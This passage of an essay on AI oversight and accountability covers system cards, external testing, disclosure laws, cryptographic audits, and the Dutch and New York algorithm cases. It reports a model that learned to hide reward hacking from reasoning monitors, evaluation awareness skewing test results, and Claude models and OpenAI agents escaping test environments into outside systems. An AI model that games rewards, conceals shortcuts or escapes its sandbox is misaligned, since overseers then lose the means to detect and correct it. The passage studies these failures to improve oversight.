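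When METR (2026) evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, it stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader who knows only that a company used external testing might well assume that the testing was meant to do this. On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, METR's short evaluations are closest to the lowest level of assurance. Its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information.

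Readers mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the biology results. In one trial, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures depend on who took part, how the graders worked, and how well people can guess what they would have managed without help. Detailed records could help someone build a weapon, so Anthropic has a good reason not to publish everything. An authority could inspect the records with less risk.

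The 43% figure comes from Anthropic's automated tests, which look for bad behaviour by putting the model in simulated situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, customers cannot correct the card's other results, which are too favourable if the model behaves better when it notices a test.

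### When an evaluator changes the result

Evaluators with deeper access can find faults that the public never encounters. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave several variants of it to SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, including one with all its biological safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant, which lacked only the classifiers that filter requests and answers, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

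Customers would probably not have noticed the fault, since all the variants with full safeguards refused throughout. The fault would have mattered if someone had found a way past the classifiers. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The public summary came out on 2 December, so customers used the model for two weeks before they could read the summary.

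Government evaluators also publish some results. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could break into a hardened simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). This gives outsiders independent evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but less evidence about whether the company's safeguards are sufficient for a model with that rating.

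### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating or deception. Anthropic gave METR access to this reasoning for its tests of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a chapter on how well such monitoring works, including a section on outside testing by the UK institute. A confession in the reasoning can be very informative, but the lack of one is weaker evidence, because training can teach a model to stop mentioning a behaviour that it continues.

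Google found an example in one of its own training runs. Developers often train models by rewarding good solutions, but models sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google penalised such shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. A model could therefore lose reward for writing about a shortcut as well as for taking it, and could avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning.

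Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted hacking-related words would have thought that the problem had more than halved, when it had grown. This calculation is a rough illustration, because the 26% rise is in features associated with reward hacking, which are not all confirmed shortcuts.

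Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where Google had hidden the model's reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to the models people use. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

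An outside reviewer cannot tell from a transcript whether this kind of pressure occurred during training. They would need the training records, which only outside-the-box access provides. They can also check the solutions directly, as Google did, instead of relying on what the model wrote about them. Even at the start of Google's run, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine.

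A model may also be able to control its reasoning when it has a motive to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the test did not yet exist. Developers can't report a weakness in a system card until they have learned to measure it.

### Three sets of rules

Laws now require companies to publish some of what they used to publish by choice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are among the most important rules for frontier models.

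| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in December 2026 | Voluntary; the Commission enforces the AI Act behind it | In force since January 2026 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| For the public | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, and a report with each new model | Largely as in California |
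| For an authority only | The full framework, model reports and incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for false statements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

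A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU code must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, normally before releasing the model. It must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company outside the code must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

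The code contains no fines. The penalty in the table comes from the AI Act and applies when a company answers a Commission request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It therefore protects the accuracy of information given to the Commission more directly than that of information given to the public.

SB 53 relies more on public documents. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, including whether any did. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they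 removed and why. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The law prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A false claim to have run a test would be much easier to prosecute than a mistaken judgement that a risk is "low", but judgements about the level of risk are the most important claims in a system card. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

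New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, SB 53. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, the regulator that investigated the Apple Card. As with SB 53, the Attorney General can sue over false statements. Companies must report incidents sooner than in California, where they normally have 15 days.

Under the EU arrangement, the AI Office receives the most information and can ask further questions, but the public may see only a summary. Californians can read more of the text, but no state body routinely receives the test records behind it. The AI Office is better placed than California's Office of Emergency Services to check whether the biology trial in the Mythos card took place as described, because it can demand the records.

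### The White House accord

Six companies accepted a further set of commitments on 29 September 2026, when executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document, which asks companies to set up four layers of control:

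- Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that models do not break into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes problems.

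The structure resembles the Three Lines Model, with an outsider added. The clause about break-ins followed a series of incidents that the companies themselves had disclosed. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had already raised its published estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

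The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

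The companies must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which leaves the auditors without settled criteria. Each company also sets its own internal standards, so two companies could both pass with very different ones. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and good practice, which may narrow the differences.

The commitments also do not specify what access an auditor should have. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover a firm that spends months inside the company or one that sends queries to a model for ten days. The auditor's findings go to the board committee. Neither the four layers nor the December dates require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government, so the public might learn only that each company hired an auditor on time.

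The accord leaves enforcement to the companies and their reputations. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls the accord "nonbinding". Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the accord may be most useful for giving outsiders specific facts to ask about, such as the name of each auditor and who decides what it examines.

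### Scoring companies on what they publish

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to compare companies' openness with a single number. "Foundation model" is largely another name for a general-purpose model. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the original method, which gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The first edition scored ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54.

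The latest edition dates from December 2025 and covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their main models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. The models include OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, all of which have since been replaced. Because the scores are a year old, they are little help in judging the documents that companies published in late 2026.

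Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies averaged 40 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the Index, which added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time in 2025. IBM scored 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Stanford HAI found that they shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

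The five companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum finished in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better. On questions about how they built their models, they earned about five times as many points on average as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may be better able to insist on documentation than members of the public are.

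A high score means that a company has disclosed many kinds of information, not that the information is true, that anyone outside has verified it, or that the model is safe. The total also treats different gaps alike, so two companies can both score 40 when one discloses nothing about training data and the other nothing about risks. The individual answers are more useful than the total for checking compliance, since they show which documents an overseer would still have to demand.

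## Objections to full disclosure and ways to check without it

Critics usually raise four objections to proposals that companies publish the code, data or parameters of an AI system. People may not understand the material, they may use it to game the system, it may reveal trade secrets or help criminals, and it may expose personal data. These objections are all weaker when the company discloses the material only to an overseer, which can hire experts, has no reason to game the system, and has to keep the material confidential. But then the public has to trust the overseer. Some computer scientists want to reduce that need for trust with cryptography.

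### Seeing a system without understanding it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a computer system will know how it works and be able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They also ask whether anyone can open a "black box", and whether doing so would be enough.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, give a more technical version of the objection. Even experts often struggle to predict from source code what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the program learned but not the rule it learned from the data. They add that understanding a rule doesn't show that it was used. For example, an applicant who reads a bank's published lending rule still can't tell whether the bank used it on their application.

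Busuioc and colleagues reply that journalists, regulators and scholars can interpret disclosed material for everyone else. Some already reverse-engineer secret models, but without disclosure they can only guess at what causes the disparities they find. If nobody acts on published information, Busuioc and colleagues blame the institutions that should have acted, not the publication. Their reply depends on someone having the time and a reason to look. Researchers would probably study a large bank's credit model but might ignore a small lender's.

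The form of a disclosure also matters. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare current rules on AI data with food nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. This is a reason to design disclosures better, not to keep information secret.

### Gaming a published system

A tax authority looks for signs of evasion when it decides whose return to audit. Kroll and colleagues argue that if it published those signs, tax cheats would avoid them, and the signs would stop predicting evasion. They see a similar problem in credit scoring. A lender cannot measure the risk of default directly, so it estimates the risk from things like credit history. Someone who knows the formula may be able to change their score without becoming safer to lend to.

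The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has replied that a well-designed score is hard to game harmfully, and Busuioc and colleagues use her argument against Kroll and his co-authors. Someone who "games" a credit score by getting out of debt has become more creditworthy, which is what the score should encourage. Other inputs, such as a person's past record, cannot be changed. Gaming mostly threatens systems built on poor substitutes for what they are meant to measure, such as one that treats water use as a sign of benefits fraud.

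The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Kroll and his co-authors also think that inputs which are difficult to change, such as annual income, are harder to game. Rudin's reply works well for most of the loan model. An applicant could borrow from a relative to clear a credit card just before applying, but the lender could look at a year of balances. The reply works less well for tax evasion, because evaders could learn from a list of warning signs what to hide. Even there, the tax authority could publish only part of its method and choose some returns to audit at random, so that nobody could be sure of escaping.

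### Trade secrets and misuse

Kroll and colleagues think a lender has a legitimate interest in protecting its underwriting formula. Busuioc and colleagues worry that companies claim such protection too broadly, and they want lawmakers to re-examine which secrets are necessary and limit secrecy to those. The Court of Justice moved in this direction when it rejected Austria's general exclusion for trade secrets.

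The US state of Idaho went much further in 2019 with a law on pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether someone accused of a crime will reoffend or miss their trial. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), everything used to create such a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, and developers cannot withhold it as a trade secret. An earlier court case inspired the rule. In that case, a defendant was refused information about how the risk assessment tool COMPAS calculated his score because the method was a trade secret.

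Idaho's original bill also banned tools that were not "free from bias". Legislators dropped the ban after a computer science professor explained that definitions of fairness conflict with one another, and another witness asked who would do the assessments and pay for them. They kept the disclosure rules, which let defence lawyers and researchers look for bias without the state first having to define it. The law may have placed little burden on developers, since it was unclear whether any county used a secret commercial tool or only simple checklists.

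Misuse is a more serious problem for general-purpose models than for credit scoring. Someone who obtained the parameters of a very capable model could train away its safeguards, and the company could not take the parameters back. There is therefore a good case for showing such material only to vetted people, even if journalists can interpret it.

### Personal data

Checking a lender's decisions requires detailed financial information about its applicants, which the law may forbid the lender to publish. The decisions can be sensitive too. Removing names does not always protect applicants' privacy, because a postcode, gender and birth month can together identify someone.

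The public usually needs the results of a comparison, not the records behind it. New York's regulator published its findings on the Apple Card without publishing anyone's application. An overseer can also sometimes avoid collecting the most sensitive data. O'Shaughnessy reports that Colorado's insurance regulator has considered testing for racial disparities by estimating people's race from their names and addresses. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but may be good enough to compare large groups.

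### Keeping the rule secret and proving its use

Kroll and colleagues want people to be able to check decisions even when the rule, the inputs or the outcomes have to stay secret. Their main goal is "procedural regularity", which means an organisation fixes its rule in advance and applies the same rule to everyone. They argue that designers have to start by building in the means of proving this, because adding them to a finished system is much harder.

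Their main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the United States grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think they collaborated with the US government. Programming errors also made the results for fiscal year 2012 incorrect. Publishing the program would not settle the suspicions, because it draws new random numbers on each run and nobody can reproduce a past result. Publishing the entries would reveal who had applied.

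The proposal relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank puts the loan model m and a random number r, called the opening key, into a public formula and publishes the short result:

c = Commit(m, r)

Nobody can work out the model from c. If the bank later reveals m and r, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c. The bank cannot feasibly find a different model and key that give the same c, so it can't secretly replace the model. The random key matters most when the committed value has few possibilities. If the bank committed to a decision without a key, anyone could calculate the commitments for "approved" and "refused" and see which one the bank had published.

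The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For the loan model, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes A, a commitment to the model and the score needed for approval, in a place with a reliable date, such as an official gazette.
2. When someone applies, the bank publishes B, a commitment to the application data, and C, a commitment to its decision.
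3. The bank adds a zero-knowledge proof that the model in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C.
4. The applicant receives the opening keys for B and C. They check that B contains the details they submitted, that C contains the refusal they received, and that A is the same for everyone.
5. If the applicant sues, a court can order the bank to open A and let an expert examine the model.

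The proof in step 3 prevents a bank from sealing gibberish in step 1, because the bank cannot produce the proof without a working model. Without the proof, nobody would know about the gibberish until a court asked to see what the bank had sealed.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a similar system for secret surveillance orders in the United States. Judges, law enforcement and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove that these are consistent with one another, without alerting the people under investigation.

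### Checking a sum without seeing the numbers

Addition is the easiest calculation to check this way. One common type of commitment is

Commit(m, r) = g^m × h^r

where g and h are fixed public values, and the multiplication follows special rules that make it infeasible to find the exponents from the result. Under the two-input score used earlier, the applicant got 6 points for income and 6 for length of employment, or 12 in total. The bank publishes a commitment to each of these three numbers, using r₁ + r₂ as the key for the total. Anyone can then multiply the first two commitments:

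(g^6 × h^r₁) × (g^6 × h^r₂) = g^12 × h^(r₁ + r₂)

The answer is identical to the third commitment, so the public knows that the hidden total is the sum of the two hidden parts but doesn't learn any of the numbers.

A real model also multiplies by secret weights and compares the result with a threshold, so checking it takes more elaborate methods. Many systems turn the calculation into polynomials and check them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the checker chooses from p points, a false calculation passes that check with probability at most d/p. When p is more than 70 digits long, this probability is negligible.

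### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the bank applied the rule it had committed to. If A is the same for all applicants, the bank cannot have invented a special rule for one of them or changed the model after a complaint. The bank can also prove that its rule has a stated property. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. The software calculates the score twice, once with each gender, and the proof shows that the results match.

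None of this makes the rule lawful. Suppose, as before, that the model refuses anyone with less than two years in their current job, and so refuses 30% of women and 20% of men. The bank could prove that it applied this rule to everyone and that reversing an applicant's gender never changed the decision. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would reveal the gap in refusal rates. Someone would have to ask for a separate proof of those rates, and a court would still have to decide whether the bank could justify the difference.

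The proof does not show that the inputs are true either. If B states that the applicant has been in the job for one year when it has been eleven, the proof still works. The applicant can spot this after opening B, but the public can't. An organisation might also leave cases out or make them up. Kroll and his co-authors acknowledge that it is harder to prove that the visa lottery's entries match the people who applied, because an official could add invented entries and give away any places those entries won. A bank that left some refused women out of its records could prove a smaller gap than the real one.

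A proof can also only establish a property that someone has thought to check. An investigator reading Earnest's list of inputs might have noticed the average default rate of an applicant's college without having thought to ask about it, but a proof about some other property would not have revealed it.

### What current systems can prove

Kroll and his co-authors warned in 2017 that their methods could be inefficient for some applications. Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far longer than doing it, especially for a large neural network, but recent proof systems are much faster than earlier ones.

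| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier fairness scheme | Similar people get similar decisions | 130 | Several minutes |
| Another earlier scheme | Fairness between groups | 62,000 | About four days (estimate) |
| FairZK (2025) | A limit on the gap between groups | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | One step of training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
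| zkLLM (2024) | One run of a language model | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A test result on text chosen by the auditor | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The four-day scheme needed about 7,600 separate proofs because it ran the model on one case at a time. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the model's parameters and summary statistics about the two groups. For example, with the two-input score, 2 × income + 3 × years employed, the difference between the groups' average scores can be calculated from their average inputs, without scoring any applicants. If men's average income is 0.5 units higher than women's and they have been in their jobs one year longer on average, their average score is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4 points higher.

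A neural network has no such simple formula, so FairZK calculates an upper limit on the gap and proves that it did so correctly. The limit covers any population that matches the statistics, whereas the result of a test on one dataset may not hold for other people. The statistics could come from a census, but a bank's applicants may differ from the general population, in which case the limit may not hold for them. A high limit also does not prove that the actual gap is large.

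*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a provider tunes its model to a known test. The auditor first states what they will measure, such as the difference in the model's error between two groups, and which results they will accept. The provider then commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test cases only after that, so the provider cannot adapt the model to them. This resembles having internal auditors write down their measure before testing, except that the provider can't break the rule unnoticed.

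The provider makes the commitment once and can reuse it in later audits. For the smaller models, this takes another two to three and a half minutes. An auditor can check each proof in less than half a second. But these times are for 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and Liang and her co-authors added up measurements of separate operations on artificial data instead of timing one complete proof. If a language model of this size assessed loan applications of that length, proving its results for the 3,060 cases in the earlier sample would take about 35 to 50 hours on one graphics processor.

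The test cases are also visible to everyone who checks the proof, so an auditor could not use identifiable loan applications in a proof meant for the public.

Proving everything a chatbot writes is much less practical, because the model runs once for each token. *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days with zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, but the proof contains some of the model's weights. The method suits a provider that mainly wants to save time and does not mind revealing small parts of the model.

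Training is even harder to prove. At Kaizen's speed, 10,000 training steps would take about 102 days, even for a network that is tiny by current standards. Liang and colleagues prove only how a finished model performs, and they warn against treating the result as a broader guarantee of the model's safety or origin. An overseer who wants to know which data a provider used, or whether it tested for bias before the sale, still needs records and people to question.

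### Inspection behind closed doors

Another way to protect secrets is to show the material only to an authority. Under a 2021 Colorado law, insurers must tell the state's Division of Insurance how they use external consumer data and algorithms. The division can use this information to regulate them but must treat it as confidential, which protects both the companies and their customers. The EU AI Act's confidentiality rule has a similar effect.

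An authority with access to the whole system can follow up on surprises and decide whether a rule is lawful, but it may not do so. O'Shaughnessy points out that Colorado's division oversees hundreds of insurers with a fairly small staff, and thinks it probably lacks the resources to judge from technical details whether an algorithm discriminates unfairly. Campaign groups cannot do this work instead, because they don't have the filings. Confidential inspection therefore answers the objections about gaming, trade secrets and personal data, but loses the help from outside experts that Busuioc and her co-authors rely on.

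A secure facility could give some of those experts access. An auditor would work in a locked room, or on a computer system that the operator controls, and could run any test on the model but not copy it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The operator would check that the results, such as approval rates, contained no parameters or personal data before the auditor took them away.

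It matters who runs the facility, because a provider that runs its own can watch the auditor's queries, learn what the auditor is looking for, and delay results it dislikes. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents also found that being on the premises does not guarantee access. An authority or an independent body would be a better operator, though a provider might reasonably worry about moving a very capable model onto someone else's computers.

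The facility could also hold a different model from the one the bank uses. If the bank had published a commitment to its model, the operator could check that the model in the facility matches it, and the bank could prove that its daily decisions come from the same model. The auditor could then search freely for problems, and the public would know that the findings concerned the model the bank uses.

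| Method | Who can examine the model | What the public has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Anyone | That the published model is the one in use |
| Confidential inspection | The authority | The authority's skill, independence and effort |
| Secure facility | Approved auditors | The auditors, and the operator's choice of model and handling of results |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody outside the company | The cryptography and software, the choice of statement, and the source of the inputs |

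Few people could check a zero-knowledge proof themselves, so the public and the courts would need experts to do it. Kroll and colleagues recall that US courts took years in the 1980s and 1990s to accept DNA testing as scientifically valid, and suggest that judges appoint technical specialists to help them. They also suggest that lawmakers could require companies either to use these tools or to show their code and inputs, at least to a court. A company with a real secret could then keep it if it built a system that others can check.

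### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid much of the problem by not using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, is its own explanation. In her view, any post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly observe that a complete explanation could serve as an interpretable model that performs equally well.

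With a points table, as with the two-input score, the applicant could work out the effect of any change without relying on the provider's choice of explanation. The table would not show how many women and men the bank refuses, because that also depends on who applies. Interpretable models therefore reduce the need for explanations much more than the need for records.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Rudin thinks this is often untrue when each input has a clear meaning, such as income or the number of missed payments. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS. COMPAS is not very accurate itself, so it is fairly easy to match. In two of the comparisons by Bordt and colleagues, simple models were only slightly less accurate than complex ones.

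These results suggest that a lender should try a readable model before assuming it needs a black box. They do not show that a readable model will always be as good. Even a small loss of accuracy could mean more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid, and the lender would have to weigh this against the benefit of decisions that are easier to challenge.

O'Shaughnessy reports that insurers already tend to use simpler models where regulators scrutinize them closely, and more complex ones for advertising or for assigning staff to claims. He also thinks the US rule requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit may lead them to prefer interpretable models.

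However, an interpretable model makes some of the objections to disclosure stronger. A competitor could quickly copy a published points table, and an applicant could see exactly which inputs to change. A company that earns money from a secret formula has little reason to want a simple one. A bank could still use an interpretable model and keep it confidential, which would at least make an authority's inspection much quicker.

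Rudin's case is weaker for images, sound and ordinary language. A single pixel or word means little, and large neural networks do far better with such data than any short list of rules. As Chung and colleagues put it, only the full model and its weights describe everything such a network does. Nobody has a readable model that can do what a frontier language model does, so overseers have to rely on tests, records and access to the model's internals.

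A bank, however, could use a language model only to find the employment dates in an applicant's documents, and then make the lending decision by putting those dates into a points table. A mistake in a date would be easy to find by checking the documents, and the applicant could read the rule that led to a refusal.

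## When disclosure and audits lead to consequences

An applicant who can read the rule behind a refusal still needs someone with the power to overturn the refusal. Bovens describes accountability as a process that runs from reporting through questioning and judgement to consequences, and it can fail at any of these stages. It failed at different stages in a Dutch benefits scandal, under a New York City law on hiring tools, and under the EU's law on online platforms.

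### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and can claim them back. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes in their paperwork, and told many to repay everything, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. A self-learning algorithm helped choose which applications officials examined. Busuioc and colleagues write that it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. They say the effects on wrongly accused families included bankruptcies, lasting damage to mental health, and thousands of children taken into foster care.

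The families learned very little about why this was happening. Some asked for their files and received pages that the authority had almost completely blacked out. The officials who reviewed flagged applications saw a high risk score but not the reasons for it, and some reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". The problem extended beyond the tax authority. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries that had outsourced an algorithm knew little about its quality and referred questions to the supplier.

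An explanation of one mother's score would not have shown her how often the algorithm flagged parents who were not Dutch. It took several bodies several years to establish that. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, called the tax authority's treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh. Journalists, a lawyer for some of the parents and two members of parliament kept asking questions. The Dutch data protection authority examined the tax authority's systems and reported in July 2020 that the algorithm had used Dutch nationality, or the lack of it, as a risk indicator, which it concluded was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people, years after it should have deleted them.

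A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, in December 2020. The inquiry examined questions that no analysis of the algorithm could have answered, such as what ministers knew and why nobody stopped the repayment demands. It criticised the civil service, the government, parliament and the administrative courts. That month the government promised wronged parents €30,000 each, and in January 2021 it resigned. The data protection authority imposed fines of €2.75 million in December 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, the second over a list of suspected fraudsters. Prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges.

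Some officials had known much earlier. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until October 2020. The adviser had inside access and her memo was accurate, but for three and a half years the only people who saw it had reasons to ignore it.

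### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must tell candidates about it, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and post a summary of the results on their websites.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

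impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

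When a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution of scores. Their employer, Holistic AI, sells such audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

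The city's rules also leave important choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

### Who published an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that only 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell students, so it may not reflect lower-paid work.

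The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so one company may need an audit while another using the same software does not. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt, or has a result it would prefer not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and because of it they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

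Employers' discretion may also have affected which results became public. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer removed a report with low ratios before the Cornell study began.

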